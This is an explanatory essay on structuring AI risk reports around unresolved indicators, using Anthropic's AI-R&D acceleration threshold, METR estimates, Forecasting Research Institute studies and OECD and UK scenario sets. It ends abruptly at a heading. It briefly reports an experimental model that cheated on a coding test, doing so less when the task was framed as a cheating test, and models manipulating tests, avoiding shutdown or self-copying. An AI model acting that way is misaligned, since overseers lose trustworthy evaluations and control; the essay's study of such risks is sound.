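# How to report AI risk when a key indicator is still unknown

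## What does it mean for a key indicator of AI risk to be unresolved?

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the point at which AI doubles the pace of the company's AI progress, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards once AI reaches that point, so the company's judgement of risk depended on a fact it could not firmly establish.

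Anthropic gave this verdict in the model's system card, which describes the model's abilities and test results. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the card with a stock-market filing from the next day, in which Anthropic declared that it had met the same threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the research is heading. But anyone assessing the risk still has to plan for two possible answers.

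In a risk report, a developer, an evaluator or a public body judges how likely and how severe harms from AI are. Safety engineers use "risk" to cover both, and in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the definition in an international safety guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm to people with its severity. They also find that technology has changed too fast for scientists to reach a stable consensus on the most capable general-purpose systems.

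An indicator is something observable, such as a test result or an event, that should affect how high people judge a risk to be. It is unresolved when nobody can yet establish its value. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's case, the indicator is the pace of AI progress and the threshold is twice the earlier pace.

Thresholds of this sort need detailed definitions before anyone can apply them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines two ways for the company to meet this one. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate, provided that automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling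 and that the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. The usual rate means both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

"Double" here means making as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. Suppose a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Anthropic adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input need not give twice the rate of progress. Figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data, support this. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that staff who used the strongest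 internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. Yet METR estimated that benchmark scores since October 2025 had grown at only 1.9 times the earlier rate. The first figure comes from informal polls and interviews about one recent model and the second from a year of scores, so they don't contradict each other. A report that used the productivity figure as evidence about the threshold would be using the wrong indicator.

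A branch is one possible answer to an unresolved indicator, together with what follows from it. In the branch where AI has doubled the pace of progress, other dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, may arrive much sooner, and evaluators have less time to look for them than in the branch where it has not. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, with or without a probability, and it may combine the answers to several indicators.

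A forecast is a probability or an estimate for something not yet known. A conditional forecast gives one assuming that a stated condition holds, as in "if the pace has doubled, a model will pass test T within a year with probability p". The forecaster takes no position on whether the pace has doubled. If the condition turns out to be false, nobody can check the forecast against events.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

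An insurer who covers thousands of houses against fire doesn't know which will burn, but knows roughly how many will. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty like this. People can measure it because they know, by calculation or from past statistics, how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases. He called the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty", which he thought usually arises when a situation is too unusual for anyone to form such a group. The automation of AI research is such a situation, since there are no statistics from earlier companies that have gone through it.

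Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty is less of an obstacle to using numbers than later writers sometimes suggest. He observed that a person facing a single case will express an opinion as a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and then treat it like any other probability. He held that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct in that one case. But the person has no record of similar cases to check the fraction against.

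Deep uncertainty is a broader idea. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, says it exists when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how the system works, the probabilities, or how to value the possible outcomes. RAND uses this definition to criticize "predict-then-act", the habit of settling on a forecast and then choosing the policy that suits it. RAND researcher Robert Lempert makes the same criticism in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), arguing that under such conditions predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

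The Anthropic case involves both ordinary statistical uncertainty and uncertainty that is harder to quantify. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is ordinary statistical uncertainty even though the interval spans the threshold. How much of the speed-up AI caused is harder to pin down. Much of the data behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in METR's words, "had multiple plausible interpretations". The size of the eventual harm is harder still to estimate. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report called it at least plausible that AI able to automate nearly all AI R&D would have very large effects, but added that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". The uncertainty therefore covers both whether the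 condition holds and what would follow if it did.

### Five reasons why an indicator is unresolved

"We do not know yet" can describe quite different situations.

- The event lies in the future. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028, and nobody can observe in 2026 whether it will succeed.
- Testing is unfinished, so nobody has ruled the capability in or out. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).
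- The test is saturated, which means that models score so high on it that it no longer registers gains in capability. Anthropic had less confidence in its August assessment for this reason, Axios reported.
- The test cannot tell the answers apart. Anthropic trained an experimental model to chase rewards, and by thezvi's account it cheated on a coding test much less when researchers presented the exercise as a test for cheating.
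- Experts dispute what would count as an answer. Readers of Anthropic's policy pointed out that its wording on doubled progress needed clarifying, and Anthropic (2026) rewrote the definition in April.

Waiting alone resolves only the first of these. In March 2028, people will be able to see what OpenAI has built. Unfinished testing also takes time, but somebody has to do the tests. A saturated test becomes less informative over time, because later models will score at least as high, so evaluators will need a harder test or another kind of evidence. Waiting may also make it harder to tell whether a model behaves well only because it is being observed. Anthropic expects that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

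An indicator can stay unresolved however much data there is, because people disagree about what counts as an answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, by METR's calculation as Zinner reports it, and most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, compared METR's later findings with the text of the policy and concluded on November 6, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that Anthropic had passed the threshold. In its own filing at that time, Anthropic still wrote of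 meeting it "imminently". With estimates this close to 2, another decimal place would settle little. The verdict depends more on which months and which baseline people compare, and on how much of the change they credit to AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but still found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

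Even when an indicator is eventually resolved, the answer may come late. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, which move only after the thing they measure has changed. Zinner points out that by the time a faster trend shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind the tested models is already done. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Its policy allows for this by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But outsiders must then judge a forecast, and Anthropic withheld part of the evidence for it.

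### Chance questions and choice questions

The answer to a chance question, such as whether Mythos 5.2 can do the work of a research engineer, depends on facts outside the reader's control. A chance question need not involve randomness, because the answer may already be fixed but unknown. A choice question is one that people settle by deciding, such as whether Anthropic should withhold such a model from the public.

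Reports easily confuse an unknown indicator with a decision that hasn't been made, because a story about the future contains both. Suppose the "yes" branch of a report describes a future in which AI doubles the pace of research, the developer pauses and little harm results. The harm is low because of the pause, but a board might attribute the low harm to the doubling and conclude that it had no need to pause. The opposite mistake is to give the board a 50% probability that it will pause, even though that decision is the board's to make.

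Decisions that belong to other people are harder to report. A regulator cannot decide for a developer and may reasonably want a forecast of what the developer will do. The developer's managers, however, need to see the same decision as an option. The report should name who decides and treat any decision that belongs to its own readers as open. Safeguards in the "yes" branch can also depend on several companies. Anthropic, for instance, separates the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do from more ambitious ones, which it recommends to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to alone.

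Some questions about chance also depend on someone's choice. Anthropic's finding in November relied on expectations about future models, which will exist only if the company trains them. Such a forecast is clearest as a conditional, such as "If training goes ahead as planned, the pace will double."

### Putting the branches together

If the author can give probabilities, a standard rule called the law of total probability combines the branches:

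P(harm) = sum over branches of P(branch) × P(harm given branch)

The branches must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible answer. The harm, the period and the assumed safeguards must be the same in every branch. In an invented example, an evaluator puts the chance that a model has some dangerous capability at 20%. The chance of a defined serious harm within a year under present safeguards is 5% if the model has the capability and 0.1% if it doesn't.

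| Answer | P(branch) | P(harm given branch) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 5% | 1.00% |
| No | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Overall | 100% | | 1.08% |

The overall risk of 1.08% is correct, but it is not the risk in either branch. If the model has the capability, the risk is almost five times that figure, and if it does not, the risk is less than a tenth of it. About 93% of the overall risk comes from the first branch, which the evaluator thinks is less likely. A different model with a 1.08% chance of harm whether or not it had the capability would have the same overall figure, but learning whether it had the capability would not change its estimated risk.

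The same arithmetic shows why averaging over a choice is misleading. Suppose, again with an invented number, that extra safeguards would cut the 5% to 1% and leave the 0.1% unchanged. The overall chance of harm is then 0.28% with the safeguards and 1.08% without them. An author who gave the safeguards a 50% chance of being adopted would report 0.68%, which is not the risk under either decision the developer could make.

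Anthropic made a similar split in its August report on the risk that its models might act against human intentions. It multiplied the probability of a problem by the expected harm if one occurs and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi accepts that this formula is true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because nobody knows how to measure its parts. The objection also applies to the invented example, though not equally to every number in it. Someone who puts the chance of a yes at 10% gets an overall figure of 0.59%, while someone who puts it at 40% gets 2.06%, but they can still agree on the 5% and the 0.1%.

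## Which unresolved indicators deserve their own branches?

A risk report cannot give every unknown indicator its own branches, because four yes-or-no indicators make 16 combinations and ten make 1,024. An indicator deserves its own branches if learning its value would substantially change the risk estimate and people can learn it in time to act on it.

The answer would change the estimate more if the risks in the two branches are far apart and people are unsure what the answer will be. For the dangerous capability in the invented example, the risks are far apart, at 5% in one branch and 0.1% in the other, and the answer is uncertain, with a 20% chance of a yes.

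The author also has to choose where one branch ends and the next begins. Anthropic's policy treats progress at 2.03 times the usual rate differently from progress at 1.97 times, but the risk at those rates must be almost the same. To show how the risk depends on the rate of progress, a report should compare values further apart, such as 1.5 and 2.8, the ends of METR's interval.

### Measuring how informative an indicator is

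*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, measures how much a forecaster can expect to gain from learning an indicator's value. It calls this measure the value of information. In decision analysis, that term means how much a decision improves, but here it refers only to the forecast.

The measure uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what then happened. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who was certain and right scores 0. One who gave the event 50% scores −0.69, and one who gave it only 1% scores −4.6. If U is the harm and c is a yes on the indicator, the expected gain from learning the answer is

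P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a new probability q and an old probability p, it is

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the invented example the old probability is the overall risk of 1.08%.

| Answer | P(answer) | Risk after the answer | KL | P(answer) × KL |
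|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 5% | 0.0382 | 0.0076 |
| No | 80% | 0.1% | 0.0075 | 0.0060 |
| Expected gain | | | | 0.0136 |

Learning whether the harm will happen would give the largest possible gain, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.0596 when p is 1.08%. The indicator yields about 23% of that. McCaslin and colleagues report this percentage because it allows comparisons between people who start from very different estimates, including those who have little to gain from any news because they are almost sure that no harm will occur.

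Almost half of the gain in the example comes from a "no". A "no" lowers the estimate by only about one percentage point, but it cuts the risk to less than a tenth of what it was, and it is four times as likely as a "yes". A report that describes only the alarming branch therefore leaves out much of the indicator's value.

The formula does not account for time. It gives an answer in 2070 the same weight as an answer next month, so an author has to apply the second half of the test separately.

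### The conditional trees study

A conditional tree is a diagram of events that may or may not happen, with a number on each link showing how much one event raises or lowers the probability of the next. In their study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record. They found the experts through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%. The group was not meant to represent AI experts in general.

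Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability for the study's final question, whether the human population will fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewer then usually asked for events by a given year, such as 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise this probability the most. The interviewee picked the best candidate, or combined several, and gave a new probability assuming it had happened. They then repeated this for later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

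The interviews yielded 75 questions, and the team wrote detailed criteria for most of them. For example, one expert had imagined AI taking away large numbers of people's control over their own lives. The team's version resolves as a yes if, by 2030, AI systems do any of five things, such as cutting off at least 1% of a country's people from a substantial part of their money for a year, or keeping at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

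Eight superforecasters then judged all the questions, spending about a minute on each. The team drew up a shortlist from these judgements and from rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views well. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and eleven experts each rated a random few. In July 2023 these superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%.

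The table gives the average score of nine indicators, as a percentage of the score that knowing the final outcome would yield. An "aligned" system reliably does what its developers intend, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
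| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading developer's AI behaves deceptively | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
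| AI spending is high, alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

The bet on the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from people by text, shows why uncertainty alone isn't a good enough reason to give an indicator its own branch. Superforecasters put the chance of a yes at 43% and experts put it at 57%, so both groups were very unsure. But neither answer would have changed either group's estimate of the chance of extinction much. The superforecasters thought a million deaths much less likely, at 6%, but on average they said that such a disaster, if met with an ineffective response, would multiply their estimate of the chance of extinction by 23.

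McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites, a statistically significant difference. This is a fairly weak test, because the websites do not choose questions for their bearing on extinction.

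The ranking within the table is much less reliable. Seven or eight superforecasters and only four to six experts answered each question, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the scores of individual indicators. One superforecaster gave the AI lockouts a 0.5% chance but said they would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of that person's total risk therefore came from futures with the lockouts (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and the indicator scored 25% of the maximum. Without this answer, the superforecasters' average score for the indicator would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%.

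The indicators that the experts found most informative would also take the longest to resolve. Those due in 2050 or 2070 scored 5.9% on average, against 0.63% for those due by 2030. The experts' top indicator, whether an aligned AGI exists by 2070, fails the second half of the test for almost any decision made in 2026. A report can still use it to guide the search for something observable sooner, such as whether a method for detecting misaligned models works on current models.

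Indicators can also overlap. Seven of the superforecasters later judged all 16 combinations of four indicators: the lockouts, the pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. On average, they would multiply their estimate by 10.7 if all four came true and by 0.3 if none did. If two indicators nearly always resolve the same way, one pair of branches can cover both.

### What has happened to the indicators since

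The forecasts record what a few people thought in 2023, and few of the answers could be final by December 2026. No AI has killed a million people. The revenue question can't resolve to yes before 2030, because revenue must double in every two-year period until then, and a panel of experts must decide the pathogen question.

The deception indicator is the easiest to settle early. The superforecasters gave it a 32% chance of resolving yes, and the experts 66%. It resolves yes if any of three events happens, one of which is a leading developer publicly reporting "deceptive" behaviour, or something equivalent, by one of its state-of-the-art systems. The experimental model that Anthropic trained to chase rewards is a borderline case, because someone would have to decide whether it was state of the art and whether its cheating was deception.

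The expert who proposed this indicator was thinking of a more serious event, in which a deployed AI system does something bad or deceptive and investigators conclude that it wasn't a mistake. A developer's report of deception in a laboratory test would also meet the written criteria, but it would be weaker evidence of danger. Anyone who turns a worry into a checkable indicator should therefore re-estimate the risk for the indicator as written.

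### Why one indicator rarely settles the dispute

In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, the institute had already seen how little experts and superforecasters persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, even though they discussed threats to humanity for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments.

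In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the results. The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, the indicators that would change their estimates the most. Most of these were due to resolve by 2030.

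The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't credit their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem.

The institute then calculated how far each indicator would bring the two sides together. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, the gap was 22.7 percentage points. One of the best indicators due by 2030 would close about 1.2 points, or roughly 5% of the gap. This is an average weighted by how likely each answer is, so one answer could close more of the gap and the other less.

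We should expect such a small effect when people disagree this much. Suppose both sides agreed that the risk was 25% if some indicator came out yes and zero if it came out no. The worried side would have to put the chance of a yes at 80% to reach an overall risk of 20%, and the sceptics would have to put it at about 0.5% to reach 0.12%. A single near-term indicator could therefore close the whole gap only if the two sides disagreed enormously about the near term.

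Forecasters who disagreed about extinction risk mostly agreed about the indicators. In the trees study, the superforecasters gave the indicators due by 2030 an average probability of 30% and the experts 42%, although their estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of 67. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100, at least where the work is cognitive. The median sceptic gave this a probability of 90% and the median worried participant 88%. The two sides disagreed mostly about what would happen as a result.

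The two groups disagree partly about when the danger would come. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, giving median probabilities of 40% and 30% to a broader set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. A test result from 2030 can't show which group is right about the centuries after 2100.

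An indicator can still be useful to both sides, for different reasons. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would change their minds. The worried participants would be reassured if there were no such finding by then, because AI would have progressed for years without these capabilities appearing. A report for both kinds of reader needs both branches and should say what the two sides would still dispute in each.

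Some indicators matter much more to one side than to the other. Among the 13 questions that both groups rated in the trees study, the feasibility of extinction-level pathogens came fourth for the superforecasters and twelfth for the experts. If an author consults only people who share one view of AI risk when choosing branches, the report may answer questions that don't matter to its other readers.

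### Can people estimate the risk within a branch?

All of these scores depend on estimates such as "if AI locks people out of their bank accounts, the risk of extinction is 10%", and it is fair to question whether anyone can judge such a thing. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that they know of little evidence that people forecast accurately decades ahead, and little experimental work on how best to ask for conditional forecasts. Their forecasters often began with answers that contradicted each other, such as a risk of extinction lower than the probability that both the indicator and extinction would occur. The survey software flagged these errors for correction, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

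The same superforecasters gave one-minute judgements in the first survey and considered ones about two months later, and their answers also changed. For indicators due by 2030, the correlation between a person's earlier and later information scores was practically zero (0.03). The revenue indicator scored zero on every respondent's first answers but ranked second among those due by 2030 in the second survey. For the later indicators the correlation was 0.99, but this probably reflects one respondent's extreme answers about the million deaths. For most of the others it was between 0.1 and 0.4. Extra thought and, in a few cases, revised wording may explain some of the change, but the exact ranking is unreliable.

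People may disagree about whether a yes should raise or lower the estimate. On average, the experts nearly doubled their estimate if the AI lockouts happened. A reader objected that such a warning might frighten governments and companies into acting, and so reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that few experts had answered, and that those who did may not have expected lockouts to provoke a useful response. It added that the worried group in the adversarial collaboration would lower its estimate after warnings involving many deaths or great damage, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

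An estimate of AI risk that assumes an unresolved indicator will resolve to "yes" combines evidence about how dangerous AI is with a forecast of how people will respond. Because people can choose their response, a report should state two different responses and give the risk in that branch under each.

The authors' broader reply to the objection is that their scores demonstrate a method that can be tested later. From 2030 they could ask the participants for new estimates and see whether these had changed as predicted. But this would test only whether people can predict their own reactions, not whether those reactions are correct. The authors also suggest trying the method on subjects where the answers come sooner.

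Track records don't yet help much in choosing whom to believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Success on these near-term questions is also weak evidence that someone can judge the risk of extinction by 2100, and even weaker evidence that they can judge how that risk would change after a particular event.

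*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes more from ignorance than from randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a single figure would hide this ignorance.

An author can use ranges in the same way to decide whether an indicator deserves a branch. In the invented example, the indicator yields 23% of the maximum if the chance of a yes is 20%. It yields 25% if that chance is 10% and 16% if it is 40%, so people who disagree about the capability can still agree that the indicator deserves a branch. The risk within the "yes" branch matters more. If that risk is 1% instead of 5%, the indicator still yields 9%, but if it is 0.2%, the yield falls to 0.6%. An evaluator who can defend a range of 1% to 5% therefore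 has good reason to write the branch. If the range extends down to 0.2%, the evaluator should first find out how much harm the capability could do.

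## How do governments and international bodies build AI scenarios?

A scenario can combine values for several indicators, so anyone writing a set of scenarios has to choose which combinations to leave out. Two public bodies have explained how they chose. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, varied one main factor, the speed of technical progress. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the government on scientific evidence, varied several at once, including who controls AI and how well countries cooperate.

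### The OECD's four speeds

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios for how capable the best AI systems might be in 2030. Progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. To build the scenarios, they reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts and projected past trends forward, then revised the result after a wider OECD expert group commented. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

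The scenarios are compared on nine scales that the OECD had already built to measure AI against human abilities. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The OECD calls the scales "AI Capability Indicators", although each one sums up several abilities.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
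| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means a system's ability to check its own reasoning and calibrate its confidence. The starting scores describe AI in late 2024, so they were about a year old when evidence collection ended in October 2025.

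The paper lists arguments for and against each scenario and gives a historical parallel. For a stall in AI progress, the parallel is the speed of airliners, which rose until about 1960 and then levelled off near 500 knots. In favour of a stall, the paper cites signs that larger models were already improving less than developers had hoped. Its arguments against a stall are that some useful new algorithms will probably appear by 2030, and that larger models would still bring some progress even if the returns were disappointing.

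All four scenarios assume that AI's abilities keep their present balance, so robotics lags behind language in each. Eight variants, two per scenario, relax this assumption. If progress stalls, for example, AI might still improve at narrow problems such as coding and mathematics, or at checking its own work. If progress continues, AI might have a poor memory or remain weak at physical tasks. The two variants of the fastest scenario go further, to human level on all nine scales and then to superintelligence, which exceeds the most capable people at most or all tasks.

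### The arithmetic behind the scenarios

The scenarios also project a more concrete measure, METR's estimate of the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes human experts. For software engineering, the starting length was 137 minutes, and it had been doubling about every seven months. Each scenario makes a different assumption about what happens to that doubling by mid-2030.

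| Scenario | Assumption | Software engineering | Using a computer | Driving without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Length doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | over 1 month | 1 day |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | over 1 month | over 1 month | 1 day |

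The "days" in these figures are days of round-the-clock work, because a month is counted as 43,830 minutes. The 24 days are therefore 576 hours of human work, or 72 eight-hour working days. Reading the figure as 24 working days would make the scenario seem only a third as ambitious as it is. Task lengths are expected to be five to ten times shorter if AI has to succeed 80% of the time.

The accelerating scenario depends heavily on one assumed number. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, then n doublings take

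7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months

This total never reaches 70 months, however large n becomes, so the formula gives infinitely long tasks in under six years. The paper avoids that result by stopping at one-month tasks, on the view that task length is no longer a useful measure beyond that point. It also calls the 10% "relatively arbitrary". With 30% the scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3% it would arrive in 2034. Even with no speed-up, it could arrive by 2037.

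The nine experts mostly expected something between the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, but all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some thought AI could surpass people by 2030, while others doubted it would match them even within decades. The experts had little confidence in their own predictions. They expected faster progress in mathematics, programming and digital assistance than in robotics, creativity or long-term planning. Eight worked at universities and one at the UK's AI Security Institute, so none worked at a company building the leading models.

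### How the International AI Safety Report used the scenarios

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which international experts review the science for policymakers, presents four scenarios for 2030 developed with the OECD. According to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, AI systems become useful assistants if progress slows, become expert collaborators if it continues, and match or surpass people's cognitive performance in remote work if it accelerates.

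The Safety Report uses the scenarios to show how much experts disagree, and it finds little consensus on which is most likely. It also projects that, if the existing trend continues, AI could complete several-day software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2030. This is consistent with the OECD's projection of 24 days, given the Safety Report's stricter success rate, but the two projections are hardly independent because both extend METR's data.

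In addition to its scenarios, the Safety Report gives a conditional forecast for one of the causes of acceleration. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Policymakers can use this figure to decide what to watch for because, unlike the label "progress accelerates", it is tied to an early sign.

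The OECD scenarios describe what AI could do but don't estimate how much harm would follow. A risk report that uses them has to add its own estimate of the harm in each scenario and state which safeguards it assumes.

### GO-Science's 32 combinations

The first UK scenarios came from a quick exercise in 2023, which GO-Science carried out to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes the method. After research and workshops, the team had 27 uncertain factors, which it grouped under five headings:

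- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and can get access to it
- how safe it is
- how widely people use it
- how well countries cooperate

For each of the five headings, the team defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team then compared every outcome with every other to find pairs that made no sense together. This shortened the list efficiently, because a single impossible pair rules out eight combinations, one for each way the other three headings could turn out. Thirteen combinations survived, and experts voted to choose five of them. More than 70 experts contributed to the whole project.

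The experts voted for a diverse and interesting set, so the five scenarios are not meant to be the most likely futures. The team also left out largely favourable futures because it wanted to give policymakers difficult problems. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of such methods, quotes an earlier researcher's warning that scenarios are "always selective and political". GO-Science did publish its reasons for selecting these five.

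Another rule was to leave out any new UK government policy, because the officials who will use the scenarios decide that policy.

### The 2026 edition

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, keeps the method but treats AI's effect on jobs separately from its use, which makes six uncertainties. GO-Science scores each from 1 to 5. A high score is not always good, because on the scale for job losses it means more displacement.

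| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them. GO-Science added Augmented Growth, which is entirely new, to balance risks with opportunities.

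The scenarios Slow Burn and Open Frontier are on the same trajectory and have the same capability score, but in Open Frontier anyone can download powerful models, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Officials can compare the two to see how much harm depends on access and security, not on capability alone. The fastest trajectory has only one scenario, which combines very capable AI with very poor security. If a policy fails there, nobody can tell which of the two caused the failure. A second fast scenario with good security would help to separate them.

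GO-Science doesn't keep strictly to its rule about British policy. In its Augmented Growth scenario, allies including the Five Eyes countries have agreed on safety standards. The UK belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, so the scenario includes a decision by the British government, its intended user.

The UK and OECD scenario sets also overlap in their sources. GO-Science thanks Hobbs for advice, and its description of robots in the fastest trajectory repeats the OECD's wording. A risk report that cites both should not count them as separate findings.

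### Testing a policy

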